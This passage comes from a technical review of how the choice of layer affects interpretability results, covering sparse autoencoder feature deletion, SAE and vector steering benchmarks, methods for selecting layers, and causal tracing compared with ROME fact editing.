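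Of the 30 conditions without a significant effect, 24 were in Gemma-3-1B. With Google's GemmaScope SAEs, only 9 of that model's 26 layers showed a significant effect. A team that picked one of the 26 layers at random would more likely than not have concluded that single-word features don't matter there.

The effect of a deletion also depends on depth. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, deleting a feature in the last quarter of the layers lowered the score of its word by 0.262 on average, compared with 0.020 in the first quarter. Early deletions mainly disturbed the layers that followed, and their total effect on those layers was about seven times that of late deletions, or sixteen times with another set of SAEs. Part of this gap comes from the number of later layers, because a layer in the first quarter of a 26-layer model has about 22 layers after it and one in the last quarter has about three.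 If the total adds up the disturbance at each later layer, that alone could produce a sevenfold difference, though probably not a sixteenfold one.

Llama-3.1-8B does not follow the same pattern. Its largest drop was 1.83, at layer 1, and the drop had shrunk to 0.28 by layer 29. The finding that late features affect the output more is therefore about Gemma, or about the SAEs trained on it.

### The same layer with a different SAE

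It is hard to tell which, because the training recipe matters as well as the layer. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, two SAE collections each have a feature for the same token, the "al" in "et al." Deleting GemmaScope's version lowers the score for that token by 0.38, while deleting the version from BatchTopK, a community-made collection, lowers it by 2.72.

The contrast with LlamaScope, a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, looks bigger still. After deleting a feature, Cho and colleagues checked whether the word's rank among the model's predictions at that layer stayed within twice its earlier rank. It did for 96 to 98% of LlamaScope features, but for 62 to 71% of GemmaScope features in the two Gemma 2 models. The LlamaScope result suggests that other features make up for the deleted one. But the study didn't include a LlamaScope-style SAE for Gemma or a GemmaScope-style SAE for Llama, so the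 difference may come from the models rather than the SAEs. GemmaScope's figure for Gemma-3-1B was 91%, much closer to LlamaScope's.

The comparisons within Gemma are cleaner. Across 627 pairs of features for the same token, the BatchTopK versions disturbed later layers more than the GemmaScope ones did. The two collections use different activation functions (the rule that decides which features switch on), so Cho and colleagues also compared SAEs that differed mainly in that rule. The difference was reversed, and they conclude that the activation function can't be the whole explanation, but this second comparison covered only layer 1. In the first comparison, the two collections differed widely in how much a deletion hurt the token's rank up to layer 18, after which the gap closed, so the size of an SAE effect can depend on the layer.

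### Two tables, two layer rules

A rule for choosing layers can also change how many findings a study reports. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for features that detect ungrammatical sentences. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word and cover 13 grammatical phenomena. They tested SAEs at four depths (25%, 50%, 65% and 85%) in each of six models. At each layer, they found the features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences than on the grammatical ones. They then switched off the top few together (15 in GPT-2 small) and compared the effect with that of switching off random features.

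Real violation detectors should pass three tests at the same layer:

- switching them off makes ungrammatical sentences more likely, by more than random features do,
- it leaves grammatical sentences almost unchanged (within 0.05 in log-likelihood, and no different from random features), and
- it favours ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones, again by more than random features do.

Hardy and Padó report the results for GPT-2 small in two tables. In the first, they count a phenomenon if it passes at any of the four layers. In the second, they use only one layer for each phenomenon, the one where it passes the most tests.

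| Test | Phenomena passing at any layer (of 13) | Phenomena passing at the chosen layer (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical sentences become more likely | 11 | 10 |
| Grammatical sentences stay the same | 6 | 0 |
| Effect favours ungrammatical sentences | 10 | 8 |
| All three at one layer | 2 | 0 |

The first rule is easier to satisfy because a phenomenon can pass one test at layer 7 and another at layer 10. Six phenomena pass the second test at some layer, but only four pass it at a layer where they also pass the first. Someone who read only the second table would think that switching off these features always damages grammatical sentences too.

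Hardy and Padó attribute the different totals to the layer rule, but that rule can't explain the bottom row. If a phenomenon passes all three tests at some layer, that layer is its best one, so the second table should also count it. Hardy and Padó may also have applied the significance tests differently in the two tables. In the second table, three phenomena failed even though the change on grammatical sentences was less than 0.05, apparently because it differed significantly from the random control. The first table's totals include passes that were not significant.

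The paper's negative conclusion holds either way, since at most one phenomenon passed all three tests in each of the other five models. Hardy and Padó's claim that the best layers are concentrated in the middle of the network is less well supported, because the chosen layer was layer 10 of 12 for eight of the 13 phenomena.

### Are SAE features any good for steering?

Researchers also disagree about whether amplifying an SAE feature is a good way to steer a model. The results from Wu and colleagues' benchmark, AxBench, were discouraging. They took 500 concepts per layer from the published descriptions of GemmaScope features and steered two Gemma 2 models towards each concept while the models followed ordinary instructions. A language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic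 mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

The benchmark covered layers 10 and 20 in the 2-billion-parameter model and layers 20 and 31 in the 9-billion-parameter one. Steering with SAEs averaged 0.165, steering with a difference of averages scored 0.239, and asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.894. The comparison between the two steering methods depends on the layer. In the larger model, the difference of averages led SAEs by 0.131 at layer 20 but by only 0.018 at layer 31. If the benchmark had covered only layer 31, the two methods would have looked about equally poor.

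Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that AxBench had used the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to certain words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce certain words. To tell them apart, they first apply the logit lens to a feature's direction, which gives the 20 words it points to most strongly. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and calculate

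P = (1 − r/V) × p

where p is the probability of the best-ranked of the 20 words, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it.

A feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.822, but its output score is almost zero. Amplifying it had no useful effect until the output became incoherent and repeated "school". A feature for "hair" at layer 22 has an output score of 0.808, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence that mentioned hair. Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features per layer in both models. Input scores were high in the first half of the network, output scores were high in the last third, and both were low in between. So a dictionary from an early layer can be full of clear, well-labelled features that are nearly useless for steering.

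Depth only partly determines how well a feature steers. When Arad and colleagues steered with features from all layers, the generated texts contained on average about 0.5 to 0.6 of the feature's 20 words. Restricting the features to later layers raised this to about 0.8, and keeping only those with high output scores raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of filtering by output score, because the score and the measure of success use the same 20 words. AxBench is a more independent test, and for it they used the same two layers of the 9-billion-parameter model as Wu and colleagues.

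| Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE without filtering, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE with output score of at least 0.1, Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of averages, Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering method), Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (a light form of fine-tuning), Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
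| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The layers are the same, so they can't explain the higher scores. Filtering accounts for about 70% of the improvement at layer 20 but 25% at layer 31. The rest was there before Arad and colleagues filtered anything. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain this remainder, and they did use a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

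Arad and colleagues also averaged the scores in a different order, which probably matters. Suppose one response scores 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and another scores 0, 2 and 2. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each response first, so both get 0 and so does the average. Arad and colleagues first average each of the three scores over the responses, which gives 1, 1 and 2, and then take the harmonic mean, which is 1.2. Their order never gives a lower result than AxBench's. Comparing their 0.470 with ReFT-r1's 0.401 is therefore unfair, because ReFT-r1's score comes from the stricter calculation. The filter also drops the concepts whose features score badly, while the rival methods' scores cover all of them.

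Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blame the feature descriptions instead. Wu and colleagues had already conceded that the automatic descriptions partly caused the poor scores. Jørgensen and Hansen made new descriptions by matching features to tags, such as "baseball", that users put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the 50 best matches. With these, SAEs came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums, though prompting was still better.

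Jørgensen and Hansen used layers 17 and 32, so the layer did change, but this is an unlikely explanation. The new layers are at 40% and 76% of the model's depth, close to AxBench's 48% and 74%. When they steered with 100 random features and their old descriptions at the new layers, the results were largely consistent with AxBench's. They had also developed the method on layer 32 and kept layer 17 out of all tuning, and it worked at both. Few studies, in this dispute or elsewhere, check a layer choice that way.

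Some of the gain may come from easier concepts. Prompting also improved with the new descriptions, and "baseball" is easier to work into a reply than many automatic descriptions. But easier concepts wouldn't fully explain why SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the concept score alone. The choice of features also helped, since the selected features steered better than random ones even with their old descriptions. Arad and colleagues' output score, one step in the selection, added only a little. Jørgensen and Hansen also set the steering strength separately for each feature and say that AxBench used one value for all. But Wu and colleagues say they chose AxBench's strengths separately for each concept, so the two studies probably don't differ on this.

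On this evidence, the choice and description of features explain most of the disagreement between AxBench and Jørgensen and Hansen, and scoring explains much of AxBench's disagreement with Arad and colleagues, especially at layer 31. Nobody has used one judge to score one set of features at every layer. All the layers tested on the 9-billion-parameter model are either a little before the middle or about three-quarters of the way through. The favourable result may not extend to other models, since Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with LlamaScope. That failure would fit Cho and colleagues' finding that other features there make up for a deleted one, though it could have other causes.

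### Parts of speech look similar at every depth

For some questions, an SAE from almost any layer will do. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) studied how an SAE at layer 30 of the 32-layer Llama-3-8B represents 17 parts of speech. For each part of speech, they looked for a small group of features such that 95% of its words activate at least one of them. They then trained a classifier on all the groups together. Because the choice of layer might "drastically affect the results", they repeated the analysis at layers 2 and 15.

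| | Layer 2 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in all groups together | 530 | 501 | 498 |
| Classifier accuracy | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Features for prepositions and similar words | 71 | 35 | 16 |
| Features for proper nouns | 22 | 47 | 60 |
| Distinctiveness of the groups | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

The first two rows support the main claim that compact groups of features carry information about parts of speech at any depth. The other rows vary much more. Prepositions need three times as many features as proper nouns at layer 2, but about a quarter as many at layer 30. Distinctiveness, which measures how much a group responds to its own category rather than to others, roughly doubles after layer 2, although Bondielli and colleagues call it stable.

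The totals may be stable because part of speech is so predictable from the word itself. A classifier trained on the model's token vectors before any layer had processed them was as accurate as one trained on the full SAE at layer 30 (both 0.88). A property that depends more on context would be a harder test.

### Dictionaries that span several layers

Several newer designs learn features across layers, so researchers don't have to match up separate dictionaries afterwards. A transcoder reads the activations at one point in the network and predicts those at a later point. A crosscoder learns one set of features that reads from and writes to several layers, so a feature that persists from layer 10 to layer 14 can appear once instead of five times. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads at one layer and contributes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and every later one. This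 helps researchers trace how an early feature reaches the output, but the design needs a separate decoder for each combination of input and output layer. A 12-layer model needs 78 decoders instead of 12, and a 32-layer model needs 528.

Kaneko and colleagues compared these designs with a new one, which trains the active features at each layer to predict the active features at the next. They measured how well neighbouring dictionaries line up by the share of a feature's total connection to the next layer that goes to its five strongest partners there. In GPT-2 small, the share was 21% for ordinary SAEs, 35% for crosscoders and 50% for the new method. Sharing one encoder across all layers gave 19%, slightly worse than training them separately. Part of the new method's lead is expected, because they trained it to line up neighbouring layers. It also did best in 15 of 16 steering tests, where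 they intervened at all layers at once and so did not have to choose one.

In GPT-2 Large, a feature for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", could be traced from layer 14 to layer 17. Other features split in two, merged or faded out across layers. A researcher with a dictionary for layer 14 alone could not tell what would happen to a given feature in later layers.

These methods replace the choice of layer with other choices. The researcher has to decide what the features should predict (the next layer's activations, its features or the model's final output), which layers to connect, and how many features may be active at once. Kaneko and colleagues allowed 64 active features in a first round of training and 32 in a second, which started at the last layer and worked backwards. They chose these limits based on how well the model's output was preserved, and a team that cared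 more about readable features might have chosen others. They also note that giving every layer the same limit may leave the later layers with too few features. Training took about 1.5 times as long as for ordinary SAEs, and their main experiments stopped at models with about 2 billion parameters.

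## Steering: effects that appear, vanish or reverse with the layer

A steering vector has to pass through every later layer before it can affect the output, whereas a probe's score depends only on the layers up to the one it reads. Later layers may amplify the vector's effect, cancel it or change it, so the same steering method can work at one layer, do nothing at another and have the opposite effect at a third. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) show all three outcomes in *TOPOSTEER*, where they steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards conscientious answers. Steering at early layers changed almost nothing. At layer 15 it made conscientious answers more likely, and at some other layers it made them less likely than without steering.

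### What the later layers do to a push

For a small push αv at layer ℓ, the scores that the model gives to possible next words change by roughly

α × J(ℓ, x) v

where J(ℓ, x) is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to each number in the residual stream at that layer, for the input x. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, base their analysis of steering on this matrix. After the last layer only the model's output step remains, so J hardly depends on the prompt, and a vector raises and lowers much the same words everywhere. At layer 5 of 32, another 27 layers still have to process the push, and what they do with it can differ a lot between prompts.

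Steering at an early layer can change how the model interprets the text, and attention can carry that change to later tokens, but more layers follow that could weaken it. The effect of steering at a late layer is more likely to persist, but the model has little computation left to turn a general tendency towards caution, for example, into a cautious plan.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate each one for emotions such as happiness after every sentence. They then tried to make the stories seem happier by adding the weights of a linear probe to the residual stream. Adding them at a single layer, around layer 9, did not change the ratings. Probes at later layers showed that happiness rose where the researchers had added the weights, then returned to normal within a few layers. When they steered seven or eight neighbouring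 layers at once, the effect lasted to the output.

Bigelow and colleagues conclude that the later layers corrected the push, which may be right. The models that interrupt themselves in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments may be doing something similar. But each later probe measures only its own direction, so the added vector could still be in the running total at layer 14, where happiness lies along a different direction and nothing reads the old one. Steering eight layers can also add eight times as much to the running total as steering one, unless the researcher reduces the strength at each layer, so the wider intervention may have worked partly because it was bigger.

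Steering a single layer was enough when Bigelow and colleagues replaced the probe's weights with a difference of averages, so using one layer was only part of the problem. A team that had tried only probe weights at one layer could easily have reported that the model represents happiness but doesn't use that representation.

### The same coefficient is a different dose at each layer

The vectors in the residual stream usually get longer with depth, because each layer adds its output to the stream. Suppose their average length is 10 at layer 5 and 100 at layer 25. A steering vector of length 5 then shifts the activations by half their length at layer 5 but by only a twentieth at layer 25. If steering changes the model's behaviour only at layer 5, the reason may be the larger relative shift rather than anything special about that layer.

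One remedy is to scale the push to the activations. If r(ℓ) is the average length of the activations at layer ℓ, the researcher sets

α(ℓ) = c × r(ℓ) / |v(ℓ)|

so that c = 0.1 always means a push one-tenth as long as a typical activation.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, argue that a difference of averages already has a suitable size, so a multiplier of 1 means the same thing at every layer. A multiplier of 1 moves the activations by the typical gap between examples with and without the behaviour. But that gap may be a large part of the activation at one layer and a small part at another. At a layer where the two kinds of example hardly differ, the vector is short and may do little at a multiplier of 1, even if a larger multiplier would work.

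The researcher can also adjust α at each layer until steering has the same side effect on neutral text, such as encyclopedia articles. The side effect is how far the model's next-word probabilities move, usually measured by KL divergence. For small pushes, the divergence grows with the square of α, so if layer 10 shows four times the divergence of layer 20 at the same α, halving α at layer 10 roughly evens them out. The comparison then shows which layer gives the most of the wanted behaviour for a fixed amount of disruption. This is probably the most useful comparison for someone who wants to deploy steering, although disruption on neutral text may not predict disruption on the prompts they care about.

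In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used a looser version of this. They tried multipliers of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 at each layer and kept only the combinations of layer and strength for which more than 28 of 32 responses were at least passably fluent. Without such a filter, a judge may count the gibberish that strong steering produces as, for example, hallucination. The filter lets them compare layers, each at its best usable strength among those tried. But the multipliers are widely spaced, so a layer that works well at 1.4 and produces gibberish at 2 would still look weak.

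Steering strength can decide whether a method seems to work. In *Steering off Course*, Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors, which add up the outputs of selected attention heads to make a model carry out a task, such as giving a word's opposite, without examples in the prompt. These vectors can have a small norm compared with the residual stream. The test was whether they recovered at least 90% of the accuracy achieved with five worked examples. With the default strength and number of heads, they did so in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. Choosing among eight strengths, from 0.5 to 64, and eight numbers of heads raised this share to 52%.

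Steering more layers also increases the total steering strength, and adding a layer can reduce the effect. Nguyen and colleagues used a multiplier of 1 at every steered layer. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama, LayerNavigator, an earlier method for choosing layers, raised the average probability of the desired answer to 73.8% with one layer and 81.4% with two, but only to 75.1% with three. The third layer may have been a poor choice, or the total strength may have been too high. Comparing three layers with one at the same total strength would help to separate these explanations.

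### Does a model have one best layer?

Tan and colleagues found that the best layer for steering hardly changed from one dataset to the next. Their 40 datasets consisted of multiple-choice questions about a model's traits and opinions, such as whether it wants more power or is interested in music. They measured "steerability", the slope of a line relating the steering vector's multiplier (from −1.5 to 1.5) to the model's preference for the option that shows the trait. They swept every layer on validation data for some of the datasets, and the best was often layer 13 in Llama-2-7B and layer 21 in Qwen-1.5-14B.

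The researchers also checked whether some datasets had low steerability because layers 13 and 21 were wrong for them. They repeated the sweep on the worst datasets and found that the best layer was the same for almost all of them, and that a different layer would not have fixed the low steerability.

The other two studies seem to disagree. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors and a related method, task vectors, on 11 tasks and up to 36 models from 14 families, trying every layer. The best layer varied widely across models and tasks, and some models didn't respond at any layer. Azizi and colleagues steered three models towards refusing harmful requests, and the best layers were 20, 10 and 8.

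| Model | Behaviour | Best layer | Relative depth | Layers tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (Tan and colleagues) | Many | 13 of 32 | 41% | All |
| Qwen-1.5-14B (Tan and colleagues) | Many | 21 of 40 | 53% | All |
| Llama-2-70B (Tan and colleagues) | Many | 30 of 80 | 38% | All |
| Gemma-2-2B (Tan and colleagues) | Many | 14 of 26 | 54% | All |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Azizi and colleagues) | Refusal | 20 of 28 | 71% | 10, 16, 20 |
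| Llama-3.1-8B (Azizi and colleagues) | Refusal | 10 of 32 | 31% | 10, 16, 20 |
| Mistral-7B (Azizi and colleagues) | Refusal | 8 of 32 | 25% | 8, 10, 12 |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the claims are stated precisely. Tan and colleagues found that the best layer was similar across datasets within a model, but it ranged from 38% to 54% of the depth across models.

Their datasets are also similar. Every question offers options (A) and (B), the researchers compute the vector from the option's token, and the score compares how likely the model is to answer with each letter. Layer 13 may be where Llama-2-7B selects a letter, whatever the question is about. Translating a word and naming a capital city don't share a step like this, so their best layers are more likely to differ.

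Task vectors replace an activation instead of adding to it. The replacement comes from a prompt with worked examples, and the researcher wants a layer where the model has identified the task but not yet worked out an answer to that prompt. The range of such layers could be narrow, which would explain why Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues often saw high accuracy at the best layer but low average accuracy across layers.

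The refusal layers are weaker evidence than they look. Azizi and colleagues tried only three layers per model, and none deeper than layer 12 in Mistral, so their Mistral result can't show that refusal is best steered early. The comparison between Qwen and Llama is fairer because both were tested at the same three layers, and the selected layers were at opposite ends of the range. But each steering vector was only the part of a difference of averages that lay along "flat" directions, where changing the vector has a small and steady effect on the output. In Qwen, the resulting score at layer 20 was just +0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1.

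That score depends on the first word of the answer, and the target word for refusal was "I", as in "I can't help with that". But "I" also begins "I'd be happy to help", which opens one of the harmful answers the paper quotes. The paper also lists the share of inputs steered the wrong way at each best layer. For refusal, the listed shares are 71%, 31% and 25%, identical to the relative depths in the table above. Across all four tasks, ten of the twelve listed shares match the depths, so most of them are probably depths printed by mistake.

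### A stable average over unstable prompts

A layer that works best for every dataset can still be the wrong choice for most prompts. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) reused 13 of Tan and colleagues' datasets, their two main models and their measure of steerability, but found the best layer for each prompt separately. On average, the best layer for a prompt was 3.8 layers away from the fixed layer in Llama-2-7B and 6.5 layers away in Qwen-1.5-14B.

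This is compatible with the earlier result. If a third of the prompts respond best at layer 9, a third at layer 13 and a third at layer 17, the average curve may well peak at layer 13 in every dataset. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the same trait can depend on different concepts. For example, a positive film review might draw on ideas about acting while a positive restaurant review might draw on ideas about flavour, and the model may represent these at different depths.

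Using the best layer for each prompt raised steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These are upper limits, because the researchers chose each layer after seeing how well it worked. Some of the gain probably comes from quirks in a prompt's wording that no rule could predict.

### When steering backfires

A steering vector can also have the opposite of its intended effect. In Azizi and colleagues' experiments, the plain difference of averages had the wrong sign at most layers on three of four tasks. A vector meant to strengthen refusal lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests from 78% to between 36 and 44%, depending on the layer, and Llama's from 62% to between 24 and 52%.

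The researchers trace this to "sharp" directions, along which a small change to the vector causes large and erratic changes in the output. Removing the part of the vector along the 15 sharpest directions raised refusal to 88–98% in Qwen and 74–76% in Llama, even though that part accounts for only 1–5% of the vector's squared length.

The correction reduced the difference between layers in Llama's results from 28 points to 2, so much of the layer's apparent effect came from a small, unstable part of the vector. A researcher who took the uncorrected results to show where Llama handles refusal would have been wrong. In Qwen, the difference between layers stayed about the same after the correction.

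The results also depend on steering strength. Azizi and colleagues used a multiplier of 5 here as a stress test. At layer 10 of Qwen, the plain vector gave 44% refusal in this experiment but 92% in a later comparison, presumably at a lower strength or with different prompts. A reversal at one layer and one strength is therefore weak evidence that the layer caused it.

### A null result at one layer

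Testing too few layers can miss an effect, though researchers worry more about finding one by trying many. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) reports a careful null result that may have missed an effect in this way. It studies the "realization effect", in which people who have lost money tend to take more risk while the loss exists only on paper, and less once they have settled it. Walsh and Barkett looked for a direction in Google's Gemma 3 4B that separates settled outcomes from open ones, and tested whether it influences how much the model bets.

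Walsh and Barkett found a direction at layer 18 from 756 pairs of prompts. In 91% of new pairs, the settled version scored higher along it. They then added the direction at the final token while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. At every strength, the median change was zero and the average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs, even at the strength that pushed the opposite way. They conclude that a model can contain a readable representation that does not control its behaviour.

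The first of two simpler explanations is that the push may have been too weak. Its strength went up to 150, while the natural gap between settled and open prompts was 417 in the training pairs. If both numbers are in the same units, the strongest push was about a third of that gap, and so about a third of the lowest strength that Hundia and colleagues tried. But the gap in the wager prompts was only 137, so the push was not necessarily too weak. Walsh and Barkett argue that even a weak push's effect should have reversed when they changed its sign. But a push too weak to change the wager would have no effect on it in either direction.

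A control experiment makes it more likely that the intervention was weak. Walsh and Barkett asked the model directly whether each outcome was settled or still on paper, which the direction should influence if it influences anything. A push of 100 raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%, and the model's accuracy stayed near chance. This test used a slightly different version of the direction, and some prompts repeated their instructions. If steering at layer 18 hardly changes the answer to the direct question, its failure to change the wager is weak evidence about how the model decides on wagers.

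Walsh and Barkett may also have steered at the wrong layer. They say that their result applies only to this configuration, and that the most important open question is whether it would hold in a sweep of layers 14 to 22, with steering at every token and at several layers together. Such a sweep would still cover only the layers between about 41% and 65% of the way through the 34-layer model. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, steering layers 21 to 23 of a 36-layer Qwen model gave the desired answer a probability of 52%, while steering layers 33 to 35 gave it 85%.

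The fewer layers steering works at, the more likely it is that a test at a single layer will miss the effect. If steering works at 8 of 32 layers, one layer chosen at random misses 75% of the time, and three chosen at random all miss 41% of the time. If the eight working layers are next to each other, testing layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 at an adequate dose would find the effect, because any run of eight neighbouring layers includes one of them. No statistical correction can recover an effect at an untested layer, but the max-statistic test can correct for the higher risk of false positives that comes with testing more layers.

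A null result is more convincing when researchers have tried many layers and settings. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors at every layer, with eight strengths and eight numbers of heads, and kept the best result. In a 32-layer model, that makes 2,048 settings. With only 50 test pairs per task, the best result probably overstates how well the method works. Even so, 24% of the combinations of model and task never reached half the accuracy that five examples would give, so a badly chosen layer can't easily explain these failures.

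### Choosing the layer with a formula

The compute needed for a full steering sweep grows quickly with the number of layers and strengths. Hundia and colleagues considered 22 layers and five strengths, or 110 combinations for each behaviour. They tested a shortcut that ranks layers before any steering. It projects the training activations onto the steering direction and calculates d′. This measures how far apart the examples with and without the behaviour are, in the same way as the separation s in Hai and Li's study.

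The researcher already has these activations from building the vector, so the ranking takes almost no extra compute. Steering only at the top-ranked layer takes 5 runs, and trying the top three takes 15.

Hundia and colleagues tested this on five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The table gives the median share of the full sweep's improvement that the shortcut recovered.

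| Where the vector comes from | Top layer (5 runs) | Best of top three (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: the answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended: average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended: last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended: last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Some individual results were much worse than the medians. With vectors from the average over the response, steering Llama towards a survival instinct raised its score from 0.23 to 0.76 at the best layer but only to 0.42 at the layer with the highest d′. With vectors from the last token of the response, steering Gemma towards hallucination raised its score from 0.24 to 0.74 at the best layer but left it unchanged at the layer with the highest d′, so a researcher who steered only at that layer would have reported a null result.

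The ranking of layers uses labelled examples of the behaviour but no steering results, so it can't overfit to those results. Hundia and colleagues then use steering results on 32 or 50 validation examples to choose the strength and one of the top three layers, but they report scores on separate test examples.

However, they don't compare the layer chosen by d′ with one picked at random. If many layers between 10 and 31 work about equally well, a random one would also recover much of the best layer's gain. Nguyen and colleagues did test random layers, and this kind of score did not compare well with them. Their discriminability measure is closely related to d′. For two groups of equal size on the same activations, it equals d′² / (d′² + 4) and so ranks layers in the same order, although they rescale the activations first.

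Their own method, TopoSteer, measures how much the difference between paired examples varies from pair to pair. At each layer, it subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and treats the resulting differences as points. It then connects all the points with the shortest possible network of straight links and uses the network's total length as the layer's score. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, if nothing else changes, more variation raises this score and lowers discriminability, so the two measures can lead to different layer choices.

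They tested the selectors on six personality tasks and five models, steering one, two or three layers at a time. The probabilities of the desired answer below are their results for simultaneous steering, averaged over all models and numbers of layers.

| Selection method | Average probability |
|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3% |
| Discriminability | 77.1% |
| Random layers | 77.5% |
| LayerNavigator (discriminability plus consistency of direction) | 78.8% |
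| TopoSteer, standard version | 78.9% |
| TopoSteer, directions only | 81.5% |

Discriminability did slightly worse than chance in the study by Hundia and colleagues, while d′ did well in the one by Nguyen and colleagues. The most likely reason for the difference is that Hundia and colleagues tuned the strength at each chosen layer, which can compensate for a mediocre layer, while Nguyen and colleagues always used a multiplier of 1. Hundia and colleagues also excluded layers before 10 in advance because earlier work had found weak effects there.

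TopoSteer's scores do not use steering results, but a researcher who tried both of its versions and reported the one that steered better would still be overfitting to those results. The standard version beats LayerNavigator in seven of the 15 comparisons, loses seven and ties one. The directions-only version, which ignores the length of the differences, wins ten and loses four. This counts against the theory that existing methods go wrong by ignoring length. Nearly all of the directions-only version's advantage comes from one model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen. Without that model, the standard version is slightly ahead, at 83.1% against 82.8%.

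Gadgil and colleagues go furthest and predict a layer for each prompt. They turn the prompt into a vector with an existing language model and train a small network to choose the layer from it. To get the training labels, they steer every training prompt at every layer and record which layer worked best. Each dataset has 1,000 examples, with 40% used for training, so the network must learn to choose among as many as 40 layers from about 400 prompts. If several layers work almost equally well for a prompt, the one recorded as best is also partly a matter of chance. Overfitting is therefore a serious risk. The researchers check for it by testing on the held-out half of each dataset and on altered prompts, and they report consistent improvements over a fixed layer in both.

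A later method of this kind, which steers several layers per prompt, averaged 81.3% in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison. It beat the standard version of TopoSteer in four of the five models but took nearly twice as long to run. The directions-only version did about as well (81.5%) without training on outcomes, but a researcher would have had to know in advance to choose that version.

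## When reading, locating and intervening point to different layers

Researchers often use one method's results to choose the layer for another. Bigelow and colleagues steered at layer 9 because their probes performed close to their best there, but steering at that layer alone did not change the model's ratings. ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model, was applied at layer 6 of a 28-layer model because an analysis of where the model stores facts had pointed to the early layers. Both choices assume that the layer where information is easiest to read or locate is also the best place to change it.

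### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researcher first adds random noise to the tokens that name the subject, so that the model can no longer recall the fact. For a prompt asking which city the Space Needle is in, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one place and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

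tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

If restoring one place raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462, the tracing effect there would be 0.5. Hase and colleagues restored the feed-forward part of five neighbouring layers at a time and scored each layer by its highest effect over all tokens.

They then used ROME to edit the model's weights so that it would give a chosen false answer to each prompt, testing nine layers one at a time. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing shows where to edit, edits to a fact should work better at layers with a larger tracing effect for that fact.

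| Used to predict the success of an edit | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the edited layer is known, the tracing effect adds almost nothing to predictions of how well an edit will work. At layer 6, edits worked slightly worse for facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

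The average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and all the others. The figure therefore doesn't show that an editor must choose the layer carefully. The high scores also raise an objection to the main result, because when nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation for tracing to predict.

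The paper's other experiments largely answer this objection. Hase and colleagues tried four different tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and three further editing methods. Across them all, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left much more for causal tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most on the task that closely copied it, which trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise.

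Hase and colleagues conclude that the two methods answer different questions. Causal tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model runs, and editing shows which weights a researcher can change to alter the model's answer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer may be able to override what other layers contribute. They don't dismiss tracing, which helped show that the last token of the subject's name matters for recalling facts. They tested only short factual prompts on two fairly small models.

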